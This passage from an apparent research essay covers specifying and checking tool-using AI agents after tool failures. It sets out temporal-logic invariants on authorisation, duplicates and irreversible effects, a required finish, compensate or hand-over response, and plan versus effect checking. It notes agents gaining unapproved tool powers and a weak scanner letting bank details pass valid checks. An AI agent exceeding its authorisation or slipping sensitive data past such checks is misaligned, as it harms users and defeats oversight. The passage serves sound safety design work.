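1. Every obligation on that effect has valid evidence about the current state.
2. The user's current authorisation covers the action.
3. If repeating the effect would do harm, no earlier attempt has succeeded or could still succeed.

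In temporal logic, this is

G(effect → (obligations met ∧ authorised ∧ no duplicate possible))

Replanning can't alter the contract that sets the obligations. Authorisation needs its own condition because a new plan may use more powerful tools than the old one. *Kaer* (2026), a replanning method for groups of agents, allows a repair to add such a capability only if the user agrees. Because a refund is also a payment, compensating actions like this must satisfy the invariant too.

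An agent that does nothing satisfies the invariant perfectly, so a specification also needs a required response. Within a time limit *T*, the agent should finish the task, compensate for what it has done, or hand over to a person with a list of completed and uncertain effects:

G(tool failure → F≤T (finished ∨ compensated ∨ handed over))

Sometimes the only correct outcome is for the agent to hand over the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on cases where an essential tool keeps failing and there is no safe workaround, and it counts stopping as the right answer.

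Irreversible effects make the invariant hard to verify. The program that computed the water tank's shield could rule out every action that might lead to disaster because it had an exact model of the valve. A verifier for an agent would need a similar model of each outside service, including how late a request can still succeed and which effects have a complete compensation. Zhu and colleagues give their controller such a model, with every possible outcome and delay, but a company using someone else's payment service may have to guess.

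Even "undo" is hard to define. *POLAR* (2026) cites the definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Whether a message is reversible then depends on what the state includes. Deleting a posted message restores the database, but people who read it still know what it said. A planner in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) requires verified preconditions for irreversible actions but lets a robot attempt a reversible one when a precondition is merely unverified. This is a good rule for software agents too, if someone has classified the actions correctly.

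Cristian's rules for exceptions work because programmers list every exit and write its handler before the program runs. An agent that replans in natural language writes its handler only after a tool fails, and it may write a different one after the next failure, so nobody can verify the handlers in advance. A system can instead check each new plan as it appears, as Soteria and ARGUS do, or ignore the plan and check only the effects.

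Checking effects is more robust, but someone has to translate each protection into evidence that a program can test. For example, "Scan the report for sensitive information" must become a list of approved scanners and a matching digest. If the list is too short, the agent stops even though a good alternative was available. If the list includes a poor scanner, a report containing customers' bank details can pass with valid evidence, and the upload still satisfies the invariant.
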